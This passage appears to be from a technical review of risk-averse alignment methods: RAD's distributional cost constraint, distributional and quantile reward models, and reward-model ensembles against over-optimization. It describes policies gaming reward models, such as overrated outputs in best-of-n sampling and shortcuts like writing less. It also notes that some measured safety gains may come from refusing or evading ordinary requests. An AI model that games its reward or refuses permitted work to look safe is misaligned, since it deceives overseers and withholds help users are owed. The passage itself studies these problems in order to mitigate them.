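$$G_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

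The weights w(q) integrate to 1 and determine which quantiles matter most. An adjustable multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF.

With equal weights, G is 1 for policy C and 2.4 for policy D. If κ is 2, D meets the constraint and C does not, even though only C satisfies dominance. The constraint rewards improvement over the reference policy but does not penalize deterioration. Where π is already worse than the reference policy, the positive part is zero, so the constraint gives no incentive to improve π there.

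The missing quantity is the reverse gap, which adds up the quantiles where π is worse:

$$R_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\pi}(q)-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\big)_+\,dq .$$

If ρ_w is the average of the cost quantiles with weights w, then subtracting one gap from the other gives

$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\rho_w(\pi)=G_w-R_w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_w(\pi)\le\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\kappa+R_w .$$

Policy D has a reverse gap of 0.4, so its mean is lower than the reference policy's by 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. RAD guarantees the full improvement of κ only if the reverse gap is zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues state this condition and expect the gap to approach zero as training converges, but they report only the difference G − R. Constraining R to zero would enforce dominance directly.

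*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that for general reinforcement learning. Its objective measures the largest violation of dominance, so improvements elsewhere cannot compensate for it.

If the reverse gap vanishes, RAD's constraint becomes ρ_w(π) ≤ ρ_w(ref) − κ. Equal weights make this a limit on the mean, as in Safe RLHF, and CVaR weights make it a limit on CVaR. Any advantage in the tail must therefore come mainly from the weights.

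### Weights for different risk measures

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained models with seven different weightings of outputs. The weightings' effects on the tail are easiest to compare by the share of total weight each gives to the worst 10% of outputs.

| Weights | w(q) | Weight on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the mean) | 1 | 10% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | rises quickly, then levels off | 14% |
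| Linear | 2q | 19% |
| Power | 3q² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3e^{3q}/(e³ − 1) | 27% |
| VaR | a bell curve centered on q = 0.9 | about 41% |
| CVaR | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% |

The linear weights give the expected maximum of two samples, and the power weights give the expected maximum of three. The VaR weights fall again beyond q = 0.9, so they give the worst outputs less weight than somewhat better ones and therefore do not define a spectral risk measure.

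A developer can also set a separate target for each quantile of interest. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) do this for rewards with a method called Quantile-Guided Alignment. They report better outputs in the targeted tails of conversation and coding tasks, with no loss in overall performance.

### How RAD computes its gradient

RAD estimates the quantiles by sampling outputs from the policy and the reference, scoring them for harm, and sorting each set of scores. It then treats the gap between the two sorted lists as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move one set of points onto the other with the smallest total penalty. Moving a policy score x to a reference score y incurs a penalty of (y − x)₊. Because the scores lie on a line, pairing them in sorted order, lowest with lowest, minimizes the total penalty and gives the one-sided gap.

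*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) had used the same connection to push the rewards of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. Sorting solves that version of the problem exactly. RAD instead adds a small entropy term, which spreads each point over several partners so that the result varies smoothly with the scores. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard procedure, finds this pairing by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.

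The remaining step is to work out how each quantile changes with the policy. If F is the share of outputs with a cost up to a given value and f is the density of costs there, the exact derivative is

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q_\pi(q)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F(t)}{f(t)}\bigg|_{t=Q_\pi(q)} .$$

The density is unknown, so RAD leaves it out. For normally distributed costs, the density at the 99% quantile is 1/15 of the density at the median. Leaving it out therefore gives the 99% quantile, relative to the median, only 1/15 of the influence that the chosen weights imply.

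Omitting the density also makes the penalty insensitive to severity. For a policy that is already better than the reference policy at every quantile, the exact gradient with uniform weights would penalize each output in proportion to its cost, whereas without the density the penalty depends only on the output's rank among the policy's outputs. With power weights, the penalty is proportional to the cube of that rank, which runs from 0 for the safest output to 1 for the most harmful. If the most harmful output's cost rose from 20 to 200, its penalty would stay the same unless the multiplier changed. A CVaR penalty with an exact gradient would grow with the cost.

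### What the experiment found

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, with RAD and with Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same KL weight and the same reward and cost models, which were trained on BeaverTails. RAD had to achieve a gap of 10. Because the reference policy's average cost was about zero, the researchers gave Safe RLHF a matching cost limit of −10. They ran three random seeds, and the figures below are averages and standard deviations across them.

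An output counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. For HarmBench, whose prompts were in neither method's training data, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each RAD model's answer or Safe RLHF's was less harmful.

| Weights in RAD | Safe share | Wins on HarmBench | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% ± 7.4 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
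| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% ± 12.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| VaR | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |

The safe share was 55% for the model before reinforcement learning and 93% for Safe RLHF. RAD raised it to 96% or 97% with four of its seven sets of weights. With linear weights, RAD's lead over Safe RLHF was within the seed variation, and with uniform and VaR weights its safe share was lower than Safe RLHF's. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues nevertheless describe RAD's safe share as consistently higher than the baselines'.

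The share of safe outputs does not show how bad the unsafe ones are. The average cost of the worst 10% of outputs is a better test, and CVaR weights clearly beat Safe RLHF on it. The differences reported in the paper imply that CVaR weights reduced this average about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, an advantage more than five times its standard deviation across seeds. Their reduction in mean cost was about 9% smaller than Safe RLHF's. This trades some average safety for a better tail, as a tail objective should. But these scores come from the cost model used in training.

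On HarmBench, which has a separate judge, CVaR weights lead by only 3.7 percentage points, less than the variation across seeds in either wins or losses. Exponential weights lead by 8.1 points and power weights by 9.7. These two sets of weights are nearly the same, and their similar results make chance a less likely explanation. Uniform and Wang weights, which put the least weight on the tail, were the only ones to lose more comparisons than they won. This pattern fits the claim that weighting the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts, but three seeds are few. The comparisons also measure only how often an answer was less harmful, not how harmful the worst answers were.

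The safest model was also less helpful than Safe RLHF. With CVaR, VaR and linear weights, RAD's answers lost to Safe RLHF's more often than they won on the reward model's helpfulness score. CVaR weights were the only ones for which answers with lower rewards than Safe RLHF's were safe more often (98%) than those with higher rewards (96%), which could mean that some of the safety gain came from refusing or evading. Models trained with the other four sets of weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The best evidence for a gain in safety without a loss of helpfulness comes from the Wang, power and exponential weights, each with a safe share of 0.96.

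The training algorithms differed too. Safe RLHF used a critic, a second network that predicts rewards, while RAD used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that compares two outputs for each prompt. The run with uniform weights partly controls for this, since it used RAD's algorithm with no extra weight on the tail. Its safe share of 0.92 suggests that the change of algorithm did not cause the improvement, but its variation across seeds, 0.05, is as large as its difference from the CVaR result.

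The experiment did not include HC-RLHF, a clipped penalty or Safe RLHF with a limit stricter than −10. A stricter limit might also have raised Safe RLHF's share of safe outputs from 0.93 to 0.96. The smallest tail that RAD targeted was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about harm that occurs once in thousands of outputs.

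## Reward models that predict a distribution

CVaR over sampled outputs and constraints on the distribution of harm both address policies that produce some outputs much worse than others. But judges can also give the same output very different scores. A distributional reward model predicts the distribution of those scores instead of a single number, so training can use a low quantile or another risk-averse summary as the reward.

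### How one score hides a severe objection

Suppose ten judges compare a joke with a plain answer. Eight think the joke is 1 point better, while two find it vicious and think it is 10 points worse. On average, the joke is 1.2 points worse. It still wins 80% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves a general version of this result, assuming unlimited comparisons of random pairs of outputs. When judges differ in ways that the data don't record, a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins. Each judge has one vote per comparison, however strongly they object to an output. This limits the influence of a few extreme judges, but it also hides severe harm that only a minority notices.

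People seem to disagree less often about harm than about helpfulness when they judge answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In HelpSteer2, where people rate answers from 0 to 4, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart. In MultiPref, where people compare two answers, judges took opposite sides on helpfulness for 43% of pairs but agreed completely on harmlessness for 87%. Some of that agreement may come from pairs in which both answers were harmless.

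### Distributional preference learning

The 2023 method has two versions. The mean-and-variance version predicts a normal distribution of scores for each output, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that output a beats output b is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training adjusts μ and σ to make the judges' choices as probable as possible.

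The model learns the spread of an output's score from how unpredictably the output wins and loses. If an output often loses to bad outputs and often beats good ones, only a large σ explains those results. Suppose the model compares an output with a mean score of 0 against a bad output at −2 and a good one at 2, each with a σ of 0.5. If the first output also has a σ of 0.5, the model predicts that it will beat the bad output 99.8% of the time and the good one 0.2% of the time. With a σ of 3, the predictions are 74% and 26%.

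The categorical version predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. To predict a comparison, it adds up the probabilities of all score pairs in which a scores higher, counting ties as half. Unlike a normal distribution, a categorical one can represent two opposing camps with nobody in between. The training objective also includes a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores, which made training more stable but can shift the lowest quantiles even when judges agree.

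Both versions treat the two scores in a comparison as independent, even though the same judge compared both outputs. Suppose half the judges score two similar insults at −5 and −4, and the other half score them at 1 and 2. Every judge prefers the second insult. A model that predicted both spreads correctly would give it only a 75% chance of winning, because it also counts cases where a harsh judge's score for the second insult is compared with a lenient judge's score for the first. Fitting the unanimous choices therefore pushes the model toward a smaller spread.

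The risk-averse score is the 0.01-quantile of the predicted distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. For example, a refusal with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5 scores −0.16. A harmful answer with a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 1 scores −0.83, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

### The 2023 jailbreak test

*Distributional Preference Learning* tested this score on jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The test used 187 pairs of existing ChatGPT and Claude responses, each pairing a safe response with a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores matched human choices between answers to other prompts.

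All the reward models used Llama 2 7B and training data from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Some of its labels record which answer is more helpful, and others record which is more harmless.

| Reward model | Labels | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
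| Standard | both | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | both | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The categorical model's helpfulness accuracy was 2 points below the standard model's, whether it used the low quantile or the mean. In the mean-and-variance version, switching from the mean to the low quantile lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points.

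These figures measure how a reward model ranks existing responses. The researchers did not train a policy on the risk-averse score, and such a policy might have found other harmful outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The comparison also leaves out a harm penalty. In the original dataset, the prompt indicated whether helpfulness or harmlessness mattered. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so the prompt no longer indicated which one applied. A developer who knows which criterion each label used can train a separate cost model and subtract its score. The paper mentions combining separate models this way but does not test it. Distributional preference learning is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, or when judges interpreted the same instructions differently.

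The predicted spreads revealed that the data mixed two kinds of label. In the mean-and-variance version, the prompt and output explained 53% of the variation in scores when the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. A developer who sees a drop like this could check the data for conflicting instructions.

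*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with a set of reward functions instead of a separate distribution for each output. The method goes through the human choices in random order and keeps the reward functions that agree with each one, skipping any choice that would eliminate them all. Different orders favor different points of view. The method then makes small random changes to the remaining functions and repeats. Using the average score over the final set gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%, while using the 10th percentile gave 15.0% and 65.7%. The 15.0% jailbreak rate differs from the categorical model's 13.4% by only three pairs.

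Keeping whole reward functions also preserves which judges object to which answers. Suppose two answers in a conversation each offend half the judges. Both may offend the same half, or each may offend a different half, but the separate reward distributions for the two answers look the same either way. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference doesn't matter when the reward model scores a single response.

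### Quantile reward models

Numerical ratings contain information that comparisons lack, since a judge can rate an answer 0.1 instead of merely calling it the worse of two. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses such ratings to predict quantiles directly. For quantile level q, rating s and prediction v, the loss is

$$L_q(s,v)=\begin{cases} q\,(s-v) & \text{if } s\ge v,\\ (1-q)\,(v-s) & \text{if } s<v.\end{cases}$$

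At q = 0.05, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.015 when the rating is 0.8, and 0.285 when the rating is 0.2. The loss for predicting too high is 19 times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is low enough that only about 5% of ratings fall below it.

For example, suppose a model is trained to predict the 5% quantile of judges' ratings. If nine judges rate an output 0.8 and one rates it 0.2, the average loss is 0.057 for predicting 0.8 and 0.027 for predicting 0.2, so the model learns to predict 0.2. If only one judge in 50 gave the low rating, the best prediction would be 0.8. A 5% quantile therefore misses any objection that fewer than 5% of judges share.

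Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, code style and truthfulness. Only one attribute is about safety. The predictions come from linear layers on top of a frozen reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Because each quantile has its own layer, the predicted 5% quantile can be higher than the 10% one, a problem that Wang and colleagues point out.

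A second network, the gating network, reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight g_m, with weights that add up to 1. The final quantiles are weighted averages of the attribute quantiles:

$$Q(q)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(q).$$

Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles differs from mixing distributions. Suppose every judge scores an output 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and each attribute has a weight of one half.

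| Combined score | Averaged quantiles | True mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | always 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% quantile | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Distributional preference learning uses the conflict between helpfulness and safety to detect harmful answers, and averaging quantiles across attributes removes that conflict. The averaged quantiles describe a weighted sum of attribute scores only if judges who rate an output low on one attribute also rate it low on the others.

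On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, Dorka's model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one score per attribute, scored 90.8. ArmoRM scored higher in the safety category, 92.2 to 91.1.

### Exponential utility as the reward

To train a policy, Dorka replaces the expected score with

$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the predicted distribution of r and a larger λ gives more emphasis to low scores. With λ = 5, an output that always scores 0.5 has a utility of −0.08. An output that scores 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability has a utility of −0.31, the same as an output that always scores 0.24.

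Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a closely related reward from a worst-case argument. An imaginary adversary may replace the predicted distribution p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a KL penalty with weight β for the change. The expected reward after the adversary's best choice, plus that penalty, is

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

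With λ = 1/β, this ranks outputs in the same order as Dorka's utility. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible score as β shrinks to zero. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Risk aversion is optional, since Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, in which a wider spread raises the reward.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the formula for normal distributions as a default when only a few score samples are available, but this formula can miss rare, severe objections. Suppose 99% of judges score an output 1, 1% score it −3, and β is 0.5. The mean is 0.96 and the normal formula gives 0.80, while the exact formula gives −0.71. The exact value depends almost entirely on the 1%, so a small sample would estimate it badly. For distributions with very heavy tails, they suggest CVaR instead.

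Dorka trained two policies from Llama 3 8B on prompts from HH-RLHF. One maximized the exponential utility and the other the mean score, both computed from the same distributional reward model. The two policies reached similar mean scores, but the exponential-utility policy had higher predicted quantiles at every level from 5% to 25%. Dorka concludes that this policy gives fewer extremely negative responses but reports no count of them. A higher 5% quantile means a higher predicted score from the harshest judges. It doesn't show how often the policy produces a response that everyone would consider terrible.

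The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the improvement could partly reflect its errors. The experiment also has no harm-penalty baseline and no run that applies the exponential to a single score. The exponential penalizes low scores even when the model predicts no spread. With λ = 5, raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the utility 33 times as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the exponential's shape rather than from the predicted distribution.

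### Whether comparisons can identify a spread

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no algorithm can always identify the output with the higher mean score from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the proof, every judge scores output A at 0. In one scenario, half the judges score output B at 3 and the other half at −1, so its mean is 1. In another, half score it at 1 and the other half at −3, so its mean is −1. Output B wins half the comparisons in both scenarios, so the comparison data is the same.

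Comparing more outputs helps only partly. If every judge scored a third output at −2, half would prefer it to B in the second scenario and none would in the first. But changing one judge's lowest score from −3 to −30 would change none of that judge's choices, so any estimate of the objection's severity depends on an assumption, such as a normal distribution.

Even the existence of lasting disagreement is uncertain when the data don't identify the judges. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code each choice as +1 or −1 and define three quantities for a pair of outputs. The average choice is m. Persistent disagreement D is the variance, across judges, of each judge's own average choice. The last quantity, a, is the share of responses that would have been a tie or an abstention if the form had allowed it. Anonymous forced choices identify m but place only loose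 limits on the others:

$$a\le 1-|m|,\qquad D\le 1-a-m^2.$$

An even split (m = 0) could mean that every judge is guessing (D = 0, a = 0), that the judges form two firm camps (D = 1, a = 0), or that no judge has a preference (D = 0, a = 1).

Two changes to data collection resolve this: letting judges abstain, which reveals a, and asking some judges the same question twice, which reveals D. D is twice the difference between the rate at which different judges disagree and the rate at which judges contradict themselves. For example, if different judges disagree 50% of the time and judges contradict themselves 10% of the time, D is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8.

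The second result assumes that a judge's two answers are linked only through the judge's stable views. If judges remembered their first answer, the estimate of D would be too large. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. The method also measures how firmly judges hold opposing preferences, not how harmful the objectors think an output is.

### Low quantiles from few judges

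Numerical ratings can measure severity, but few outputs have enough ratings to estimate a low quantile. If 5% of judges would find an output severely harmful, a panel of five has a 77% chance of including none of those judges. A panel needs 59 judges to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

When an output has only a few ratings, a model has to infer the low quantile from similar outputs. Dorka does not train on conflicting ratings of the same output and leaves that to future work. The spread that the quantile model learns can therefore come from differences between outputs that the frozen language model represents similarly, even if every judge would agree on each one. Training on more outputs would not distinguish this source of spread from disagreement among judges. Predictions for an output unlike anything in the training data are also uncertain because the data is limited, and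 neither method measures that uncertainty.

The assumed shape of the distribution matters most where there are the fewest ratings. The following example fits a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance to two sets of scores.

| Scores | Lowest actual score | 0.01-quantile of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of judges give 1, 5% give −5 | −5 | −2.3 |
| 60% of judges give 1, 40% give −1 | −1 | −2.1 |

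A response that draws a few severe objections gets almost the same risk-averse score as one that draws many mild objections. Fitting a normal distribution understates the severe objections by more than half, and when there are many mild ones, it predicts scores that no judge would give.

### Diffusion reward models

The newest method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. Wang and colleagues generate possible scores for an output with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They draw 32 scores to approximate the predicted distribution. That is too few to estimate a 0.01-quantile, since a set of 32 has about a 72% chance of containing no score from the lowest 1%.

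The diffusion model's predicted distributions of helpfulness scores were closer to repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2 than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. The average distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others. It predicted separate groups of scores for 63% of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most 1 point.

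Risk-averse scoring made little difference to accuracy on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues scored each response by its mean predicted reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, then picked the response with the highest score. On the harmlessness part of a reward model benchmark, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 74.7% with two candidates and from 62.5% to 62.8% with three.

Setting uncertain cases aside helped more. Accuracy on harmlessness comparisons rose from 74.0% to 78.5% when the model skipped the 30% where the predicted scores overlapped most. A developer could send these cases to human reviewers. However, close scores from an ordinary reward model also indicate uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the predicted distributions identify errors better than close scores do.

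They also trained a policy with the diffusion model as its reward model. On MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, this policy outperformed policies trained with two standard reward models. Those benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so the experiment does not measure how often the policy produces harmful ones.

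## Penalties for reward model disagreement

Scores for an output can also vary because the reward model was trained on too little similar data. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may then score the output very differently, even if every human judge would agree about it. Penalties for this kind of uncertainty are meant to prevent over-optimization, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while its outputs get worse by human judgment.

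### How training finds overrated outputs

The simplest way to optimize a reward is best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores every output correctly except for one in 1,000, which has a true quality of −5 and a reward of 10.

| Outputs sampled (n) | Chance of keeping an overrated output | Average reward | Average true quality |
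|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The reward keeps rising, but true quality rises only slightly and then collapses. Reinforcement learning can take this further, because each update makes the overrated output more common.

Human ratings throughout training would be expensive, so researchers often simulate them. In a design that Leo Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. It labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual result, in which the gold score improves for a while and then often falls as the smaller model's score keeps rising.

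### Estimating the uncertainty

The most direct estimate of disagreement comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ only in their random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds usually chose different winners from the same 16 outputs, and their agreement fell further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

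Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for an ensemble. It freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them, so five members can share one large model. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that members trained this way were too similar to give useful estimates of uncertainty, so they added a training term that pushes the corrections in different directions.

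An ensemble needs even less compute if its members share everything except the last layer, so that each member is a single linear "head". *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted over-optimization better than linear heads did. It also cites work that averages several models' weights into one model, which takes little compute to run but doesn't provide a spread of scores.

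Other methods need only one reward model. Its last layer computes the reward as φ·e(x, y), where e is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and output, and φ is a list of learned weights. A Bayesian last layer treats φ as uncertain. The Laplace approximation, a standard way to do this, fits a normal distribution around the best weights. If d is the difference between the embeddings of two compared outputs and p is the predicted chance that people prefer the first, the variance of an output's score is

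$$e^{\top}H^{-1}e,\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}.$$

The variance is small in directions that many comparisons have tested and large elsewhere. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a related formula:

$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{outputs}}e\,e^{\top}.$$

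The matrix M is a sum over individual outputs instead of differences between outputs. This matters when the two answers in every pair share some property. If all the answers are polite, for example, the comparisons provide no information about the value of politeness, and the Laplace variance stays high in that direction. But M is still large in that direction, so U could be low even for a rude answer.

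### How much reward models disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured disagreement among ten reward models on a scale from 1 to 20. Each model was a linear head on the same frozen copy of Gemma 2B, an open Google model, and all ten learned from the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The researchers tested them on the four parts of RewardBench, which gives each prompt a better and a worse answer.

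| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the better answer's score | Median variance of the gap between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, but most of this disagreement disappears when the ten models compare two answers to the same prompt. If their errors on the two answers were independent and equally large, the variance of the gap between the two scores would be twice that of a single score. The values in the last column are much smaller, which means that a model that scores one answer high usually scores the other high too.

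Part of the reason is that comparisons leave the zero point for each prompt arbitrary, so the models' scores can differ by a constant. These offsets distort any rule that compares scores across models. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the lowest-score rule always uses that model's score and ignores the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

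### Turning disagreement into a lower reward

Suppose five reward models without such offsets score output A at 7, 7, 6, 7 and 8, and output B at 10, 9, 3, 10 and 8. They score a third output, C, at 9, 10, 10, 9 and 10, although people would give it a 2.

| Rule for combining the scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Median | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
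| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 7.0 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 3 | 9 |

B ranks above A by mean or median score, but A ranks above B after subtracting one standard deviation or when using the lowest score. With a penalty, A ranks higher only if the developer subtracts more than about half a standard deviation, or more than 0.16 times the variance. Using the lowest of the five scores requires no penalty weight. If each reward model is equally likely to be right, the lowest score is also the CVaR at α = 0.2, taken over reward models instead of outputs.

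Output C wins under every rule. No rule based only on these five scores could reject it, because an excellent answer might receive the same scores. The cautious rules can also reject a good output. If B deserves a 9, the one model that gave it a 3 is wrong, and these rules discard the better answer.

### Adversarial optimization within a confidence region

AdvPO, by Zhang and colleagues, trains the policy against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the data. The candidates are reward functions whose last-layer weights φ lie within a region around the learned weights φ̂. To avoid being too pessimistic, the objective measures the policy's reward relative to that of a set of acceptable answers, such as human-written ones.

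Let g be the average embedding of the policy's outputs minus the average embedding of the acceptable answers. The reward is linear in φ, so the worst case has an exact solution:

$$\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\phi\cdot g=\hat\phi\cdot g-b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

AdvPO maximizes this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. Its uncertainty term depends on the average embedding, whereas an ensemble penalty applies to each output separately. If half the outputs move in an unfamiliar direction and the other half move equally far in the opposite direction, the average hardly changes, so the uncertainty term adds almost no penalty. Zhang and colleagues regard the separate penalties as needlessly pessimistic because a single plausible reward function can't overrate both groups for that feature.

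That reasoning makes sense for average quality but works poorly for rare harm. In the resulting training signal, the penalty on an output is proportional to eᵀM⁻¹g, which measures how closely the output matches the policy's overall drift. An output that occurs once in 10,000 samples hardly affects that drift. If it differs from the drift in every relevant direction, it gets no penalty, however unfamiliar it is.

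### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In most of these ensembles, each model had only 44 million parameters, while the policy had 1.4 billion. They reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate human inconsistency.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Using the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting a variance penalty prevented any visible over-optimization, but using the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

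With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from the reference policy before its outputs got worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and were less optimistic. In best-of-n sampling of summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% when the five had different pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the models, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

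The members of an ensemble also shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the outputs contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them short and vague, with fewer numbers that could be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

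The result for factual accuracy is the most relevant to harm. The ensembles helped little there, and Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to every reward model rewarding the simple strategy of writing less. Refusal is a similar shortcut for harmlessness, and all the models in a harmlessness ensemble might reward it too.

### Results for the cheaper methods

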